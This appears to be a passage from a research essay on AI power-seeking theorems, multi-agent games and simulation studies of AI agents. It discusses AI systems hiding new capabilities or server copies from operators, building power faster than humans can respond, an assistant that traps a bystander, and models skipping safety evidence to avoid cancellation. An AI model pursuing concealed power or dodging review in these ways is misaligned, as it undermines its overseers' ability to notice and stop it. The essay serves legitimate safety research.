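The pairing of goals fails if other agents respond to the goal itself. In the two-door example, suppose a rival works behind the right door and knows the robot's goal. If the robot goes right, he locks whichever of B and C it prefers, and it has to settle for the other.

When the rewards for A, B and C are 2, 3 and 1, the robot used to go right and enter B for a reward of 3. Now the rival would lock B and leave the robot with 1, so it goes left and gets 2. It also switches to going left when the rewards are 2, 1 and 3. Four of the six permutations now favor the left door, which reverses the earlier majority. The robot's POWER just inside the right door is now 1/3, the average of the worse of two rewards, which is less than the 1/2 behind the left door.

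In the proof, swapping the rewards for A and B always turned a goal that favored the left door into one that favored the right. With the rival present, swapping them in 2, 3, 1 gives 3, 2, 1, and both goals favor the left door. The proof assumed that the same rooms stay open after the swap, but the rival changes which room he locks when the robot's goal changes. If he always locked C, each door would lead to a single open room and the six goals would split evenly.

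If the rival could judge the robot only by what it had already done, we could include the robot's past acts in the description of each state and write his response into the probabilities, as with the guard. The pairing fails if he has other information about the robot, for example because he trained it, can read its program, or knows what robots of its kind usually want. Developers have more of this kind of knowledge about an AI system than most people have about one another.

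Gallow gives an example in which people read an agent's program, though he uses it to illustrate a dispute about planning. Sia, an imaginary superintelligent agent, wants only paperclips. Yesterday some people studied her program to predict whether she would give them one paperclip at the end of the game, and they awarded her 100 paperclips if they predicted she would. She can now give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing their prediction.

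Once she hears the prediction, she has nothing to gain by giving up a paperclip. The people will have foreseen this, so she can expect to end up with nothing. If she stays ignorant, she will give up the paperclip, because doing so is good evidence that she has the 100. She then ends up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9, so she spends 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction. This assumes that she follows evidential decision theory and can't bind her later self. If she could stick to a plan, she would decline to spend the 90, give up the one paperclip anyway, and keep 99.

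Being readable can also give an agent a reason to change its goals. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect agents to resist such changes in most cases, but Bostrom lists this as an exception. An agent may miss out on good deals because its partners can't trust it, so it might adopt keeping its word as a final goal and let them check that it has done so. Row could have made her promise to play T believable in the same way.

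### A measure for several players

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* extends POWER to games, using a definition that Stavrianos developed with Turner as his mentor. Each player's goal is drawn at random, and each player has a strategy that determines how she acts given her goal. A player's POWER is the highest expected payoff she could get by choosing the best action for each possible goal, averaged over those goals, while the others keep to their strategies.

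The other players now have goals of their own, but they still do not respond. In the comments on Stavrianos's post, Turner describes the measure as a player's average maximum reward, "assuming everyone else follows the strategy profile". A strategy profile is the list of every player's strategy.

We can apply this to the T/B game by giving Row only the goal in the original table. If Column keeps playing L, gaining B raises her POWER from 3 to 4. But in equilibrium, gaining B lowers her payoff from 3 to 1. The definition would also give 1 if we fixed Column's strategy at R, but it doesn't specify which strategy to fix, so we first have to work out how he will respond to B.

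Turner says in the same discussion that the theorems aren't meant to cover commitment. He mentions Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off her steering wheel wins, because the other has to swerve. Against a fixed opponent, giving up options can never raise the best payoff available, so losing the steering wheel can't count as a gain under this measure.

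Stavrianos's main result is about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' POWERs add up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only in a Nash equilibrium. In chess, for example, the total is 0 if we score a win as 1 and a loss as −1. If two beginners both play badly, each could beat the other by finding the best replies, so each has a POWER of 1 and the sum is 2.

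A player's POWER is at least the payoff she expects, because she could always keep her own strategy, and the two are equal only if that strategy is her best reply. Summing over all players proves the result. As players improve, they leave one another fewer mistakes to exploit, and the sum of their POWER falls towards the total payoff available. Stavrianos suggests that gaining POWER therefore tends to come at other players' expense, and hopes to extend the idea to games where interests partly align.

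This supports the worry that capable agents with opposed goals will compete for power. It doesn't show whether a particular agent gains when the others see it acquire a new ability, because it compares players within one set of strategies and doesn't account for how the strategies change.

### When the assumption does no harm

If an agent can hide its new options, others have nothing new to respond to. When Row has B and Column doesn't know it, Row gets 4, exactly the value given by the fixed-strategy measure. The power-seeking argument is therefore strongest for power that nobody else can see, such as copies of an AI system on servers that its operators don't know about.

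The assumption is also harmless in pure conflict, where a new option can't lower its owner's equilibrium payoff even if the opponent sees it. The example of the rival behind the right door is consistent with this, because he could lock rooms on only one side. If he could lock one room wherever the robot went, he could shut it out completely on the left, but it would still have a room to enter on the right. An AI system is not in pure conflict with its customers, suppliers and operators. Like Row, it gets more from them than it could get by force, and it could lose the difference.

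An agent may also be too strong for anyone to stop. Gaining the ability to attack Ben lowered Anna's payoff from 2 to 0, because he pre-empted her. Suppose instead that his attempt works only with probability *s*, and that when it fails she attacks and gets 3. Ben still pre-empts, since even a small chance of success is better for him than none. But Anna's average payoff is 3(1 − *s*), which is more than 2 if *s* is below one third. She is then better off with the ability, even though Ben knows about it and does everything he can to stop her.

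Tarsney draws a similar contrast when he asks how much his results can predict. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent's goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, so most agents with a good chance of getting it will want it unless they already expect to do very well or would have to sacrifice a great deal for it. But in "a complex multipolar world", where even the strongest agents can't hope for anything like absolute power and seeking power is usually risky, he thinks the results may be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

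Bostrom makes much the same distinction. His clearest cases involve a singleton, an agent that has no serious rivals and can decide policy for the whole world alone. He writes that if an agent thinks equally powerful agents may exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways "that we do not currently fully comprehend". He allows that these considerations may qualify his own examples in important ways.

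Even absolute power, as Tarsney defines it, can depend on how others are disposed to behave. He imagines a group ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but are so meek that they would go along with anything else one of them suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney uses the case to show that one person's power need not reduce anyone else's, though he adds that it probably will when people want different things and won't give way. The case also shows that this sort of power can be fragile, since the others might stop going along if one person started choosing the toppings every week.

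Gallow's distinction between what is worth having and what is worth pursuing also applies here. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might fail anyway. Similarly, an AI system could find near-absolute power extremely useful and still be mistaken to pursue it, if others would notice the attempt and could stop it.

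An agent may be easy to stop while it is still building the ability that would make it unstoppable. Suppose Anna builds hers gradually and Ben can see her doing it, so that *s* falls slowly from 1 to 0. Until *s* drops below one third, she is worse off than if she had never started, and Ben has strong reason to act early. She could avoid this disadvantage by hiding what she is building or by building it faster than Ben can respond.

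## Simulations and tests with several artificial agents

The power-seeking theorems assume that all other agents follow a fixed rule. A simulation can test that assumption only if the other agents keep adapting after one agent gains an option. Two studies of AI and power put several learners in one environment, but both fix the policies of the agents that represent people before the AI starts to learn.

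### A human who stops learning

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents in a small maze. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI. They learn one after the other:

1. Each agent gets a random goal, which assigns a separate reward between 0 and 1 to every arrangement of the two agents in the maze.

2. H learns the best policy for its goal while A moves at random.

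3. The researchers freeze H's policy, and A learns the best policy for its own goal against it.

4. They repeat this for many pairs of goals. An agent's POWER in an arrangement is the average future reward it gets from there.

A's POWER therefore measures how well A does with its best reply to H, while H's POWER measures how well H's old policy works now that A has learned. H's moves can depend on where A is, but only through the rule H learned earlier. Because that rule is fixed, an extra option can't lower A's POWER, for the reason given in the menu proof. The simulation can show how A's options affect H, but not whether A would be worse off for having them if H could adapt.

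Even when the two agents' goals were unrelated, arrangements that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. In one comparison, H's POWER was 0.680 when A stood in a corridor and 0.653 when A stood at a junction, where A could move in more directions. The table shows the correlation between the agents' POWERs across all arrangements.

| | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
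|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The agents compete even when they can pass through each other, because each one's rewards depend on where both of them are. Suppose H chooses a row of a two-by-two table, A chooses a column, and each has its own random reward for each of the four cells. If A can choose only the first column, H takes the better of two cells and gets 2/3 on average, while A gets 1/2. If A can choose either column, A's average rises to 2/3. H can no longer predict the column, so it picks the row with the better average, and its own average falls to about 0.62 even though A isn't trying to hurt it.

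If each agent cared only about its own square, A's position wouldn't matter to H unless A got in the way. So the finding that unrelated goals lead to competition depends on both agents caring about the same things. Assigning random rewards to every joint arrangement guarantees that they do. People and AI systems may often care about the same things, such as land and electricity, but we can't learn how often from the simulation.

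When the agents couldn't share a square, a far-sighted A had the most POWER where it could trap H in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo found that this advantage appeared fairly abruptly as they made the agents more patient. H can't learn from being trapped, but a human who could would start to avoid the corridor.

Shared goals remove the conflict. On a smaller grid, making the agents' goals identical in about one draw in five, and unrelated in the rest, raised the correlation between their POWERs from about −0.5 to zero. When the goals were always identical, H did slightly better when A occupied the central square than when H did, because A was better at pursuing their shared goals.

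Harris and Suo froze H partly because, if both agents kept adapting, the game could have several equilibria and POWER would have no single value. They accept that their setting models a limiting case, in which an AI learns so much faster than people that people seem to stand still. They don't think it is a good model of the transition to that point, when people can still respond.

### Helping one person at another's expense

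*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies an assistant that doesn't know its user's goal and tries to help by raising her empowerment, a measure of how much her actions affect which states she ends up in. The user shares the space with a bystander, and the two first learn together while the assistant acts at random. The researchers then stop training them and train the assistant, so neither person adapts to what the assistant has learned.

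They tested four small maps with walls, boxes and a narrow hallway. Both people can reach their goals without costing each other anything.

- An assistant that can push and pull boxes frees the user from a corner by pushing a box that shuts the bystander in the hallway. It could have helped her just as much by stepping aside.
- An assistant that can only push boxes helps the user less, but harms the bystander about as much.
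- An assistant without a body, which can move any box, also leaves the bystander worse off.
- An assistant that can also freeze the bystander for four time steps learns to do so more and more often.

The researchers then made 110 versions of the first map. In 106 of them, the user's empowerment rose during training while the bystander's fell. This is weak evidence about how common the problem is, because only the positions of the key and the goals changed. The walls, boxes and starting positions stayed the same, and the assistant couldn't see anyone's goal. Yang and colleagues point out that the harm requires a bottleneck like the hallway.

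In about half of the 106 versions, an assistant trained to raise the sum of both people's empowerment left the bystander with about 2% more empowerment than an assistant that acted at random. In the rest, there was no clear difference. But the user earned significantly less than she did with an assistant that served only her.

The user always keeps what she gains at the bystander's expense, because the bystander can't do anything about it. A real bystander might have the robot switched off, and the user would then lose its help.

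### Learners who adapt to one another

*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates 200 commuters who all keep learning which routes to take from how long their own past trips took. Half start from one place and half from another, and all have the same destination. As in Braess's example, adding a link that takes no time to travel makes everyone's trip longer in equilibrium, raising the total travel time from 300 to 400 units.

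With the link open, commuters who all learned at the same speed ended up with a total between 300, the lowest possible, and 400, so the paradox occurred only partially. When commuters from one starting point learned faster than those from the other, the slower learners had longer trips, and opening the link widened the gap. In a model of the Amsterdam metro, by contrast, each new line lowered the total cost in equilibrium.

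*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) repeated the experiment on Braess's network by Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, using 18 copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, instead of people.

The researchers varied how they described earlier rounds to the agents. Each agent saw either the full transcript or a summary, either everyone's choices or only its own, and either its earnings or its regret, meaning how much more the best route would have earned it. The table shows the average number of agents, out of 18, that used the link.

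| | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, everyone's choices | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Earnings, own choices only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, everyone's choices | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, own choices only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

People in the original experiment averaged 14.8, and the equilibrium is 18. So the same model can nearly avoid the harmful link or almost always take it, depending on the wording of its history. Agents with a summary were better at finding the route that was best for each of them, so they generally earned less with the link than agents with a full transcript.

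Agents stayed further from equilibrium when they could see everyone's choices, whereas Gisches and Rapoport found a small difference in the opposite direction among students. Goodyear and colleagues noticed that agents with this information sometimes followed the crowd when they should have avoided it. They tested only one model, which is now old and whose training data may have included text about Braess's paradox. Different groups played with and without the link, so no group played both before and after it was added.

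Other traffic studies with language models don't test a harmful link. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents choosing between two routes settled into equilibrium, but the study didn't add a third route. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, Sun and Li (2025) added a toll road that was worse than the existing toll road, and the simulated travelers shifted towards the existing one. Shoppers often shift in a similar way when a shop adds a decoy, a product that makes a similar one look good by comparison. An agent like this can lose by gaining an option even when it is alone, because the new option changes how it ranks the old ones. The menu proof rules this out by assuming that each act keeps its value when the menu grows.

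### One agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that serves several users with a team in which each user has their own agent. The agents were recent language models. They didn't train during the test, but within each run they could send messages and respond to what the others did.

The users shared a computing budget, an approval queue for code fixes with a deadline, the calendar of a fully booked clinic, or a group order or booking. The table shows how two of Anthropic's models did in the first three settings. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs. The other figures are percentages of the best achievable result.

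| | Opus 5: one agent for all | Opus 5: one each | Sonnet 5: one agent for all | Sonnet 5: one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code fixes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, the single agent honored one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

An ideal single agent can't do worse than separate agents, for the same reason that a planner who assigns every driver's route on Braess's roads can't do worse than drivers who choose their own. But Braess compared the same drivers with and without a link, while Paliskara and colleagues compared one decision-maker with many and didn't add an option.

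The causes also differ, since Braess's drivers lose even though each takes the best route available, while many of the agents performed badly. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the fourth setting, the agent placing the order had almost always been sent the special request, but often placed the order before reading it.

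Simple fixes therefore worked. When the researchers reran Opus 5's failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran the orders unchanged. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and follow up on what other callers said raised Opus 5's teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. In Braess's network, by contrast, better instructions for reaching the destination quickly would only keep drivers on the added link.

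The closest thing to an added option in these tests is the ability to send messages. It helped a lot with the computing budget, where Opus 5's teams managed only 7% without it. In the clinic, however, Opus 5's teams did better without it, with 81% compared to 70% in the runs that allow a comparison. Agents who couldn't send messages there could still read shared patient notes. Messages may have distracted the agents who had them, and nothing suggests that anyone exploited those agents' ability to send messages.

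Shared information can also hurt without any strategic response. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Groups using the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. This fell to 5.1 when all nine agents saw the same extra number in their instructions, and rose to 7.3 when each saw a different number. Copies of one model with identical instructions probably tend to make the same choice, and different numbers help them spread out. With another model, Gemini, the shared number did no harm.

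### Declining a safety report

Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, let four language models look at safety evidence before deciding whether to launch a system. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and canceling earned 0. In a set of 50 scenarios, all four models always looked when looking carried no point penalty and had no other consequences. When looking lost them 60 points, they looked in 18% to 72% of decisions, depending on the model. Across the main experiment, none of the models' stated reasons for skipping the evidence was strategic ignorance.

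The models judged the value of the evidence poorly. If an undetected problem always caused a failure, looking would save 150 points whenever there was a problem, so it would be worth 15 points on average if the chance of a problem was 10%, and 105 if it was 70%. Yet raising the chance from 10% to 70% made the models at most 21 percentage points more likely to look.

In one version, looking was free but could lead to a review that delayed or canceled the launch, so looking could change the outcome, as opening the oven door did for the cook. OpenAI's o3 looked only 40% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked 90% of the time, while the other two models always looked. When Tafveez removed the threat of cancellation but kept the duty to fix any problem, o3 looked 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 looked 96% of the time. So a model can decline free information because of the consequences of looking.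 But o3 learned about the review from its instructions, so it didn't have to work out how another agent would respond.

### Would a trained agent refuse visible power?

There seems to be no published test that offers a trained agent an option it should refuse because others will see that it has the option and respond. Researchers have studied the related problem of giving up options. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) studies games in which agents can rule out some of their own actions before they play. This can help when it removes a threat, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does best by betraying the other whatever the other has promised. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) models an assistant that commits to doing one task if a person presses the first button and another if she presses the second. Because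 the assistant has given up its later choice, she can get what she wants.

The T/B game could serve as the missing test. Suppose Row usually has only T, but in a fifth of the rounds she is also offered B, which she can accept or refuse. Both players learn over many rounds, except where the experimenter holds Column's strategy fixed. The table shows Row's payoff in rounds with an offer, once learning has settled.

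| | Row takes B | Row refuses B |
|---|---|---|
| Column always plays L | 4 | 3 |
| Column learns but can't see whether Row has B | 4 | 3 |
| Column learns and can see whether Row has B | 1 | 3 |

A Row who has learned how Column responds will take B in the first two cases and refuse it in the third. One who takes B every time acts as if Column followed a fixed rule. One who always refuses it may just have a habit of refusing options. To check for this, the experimenter could raise Row's payoff for playing B against R from 1 to 3.5. She should then take B even when Column can see it.

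Offers have to be rare in the second case, because Column would learn to play R if Row had B in more than half the rounds. In the third case, training has to last long enough for Row to learn to refuse B. At first B would yield 4 there too, and refusing it would benefit Row only after Column had learned to play R in reply. The people in Poulsen and Roos's experiment also needed several rounds to learn to refuse. With language models, the experimenter should disguise the game, since the models may know the textbook version.

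A similar test could use Harris and Suo's maze. After A had learned to trap H, H would resume learning and would have a way to shut A out. The researchers could then see whether A stopped moving towards the corridor when H was watching.

The experimenter could also let Row choose whether to take B openly or in secret. A Row who refuses B when Column is watching should then take it in secret, so her refusals in the third case would be poor evidence of what she does when nobody can see.
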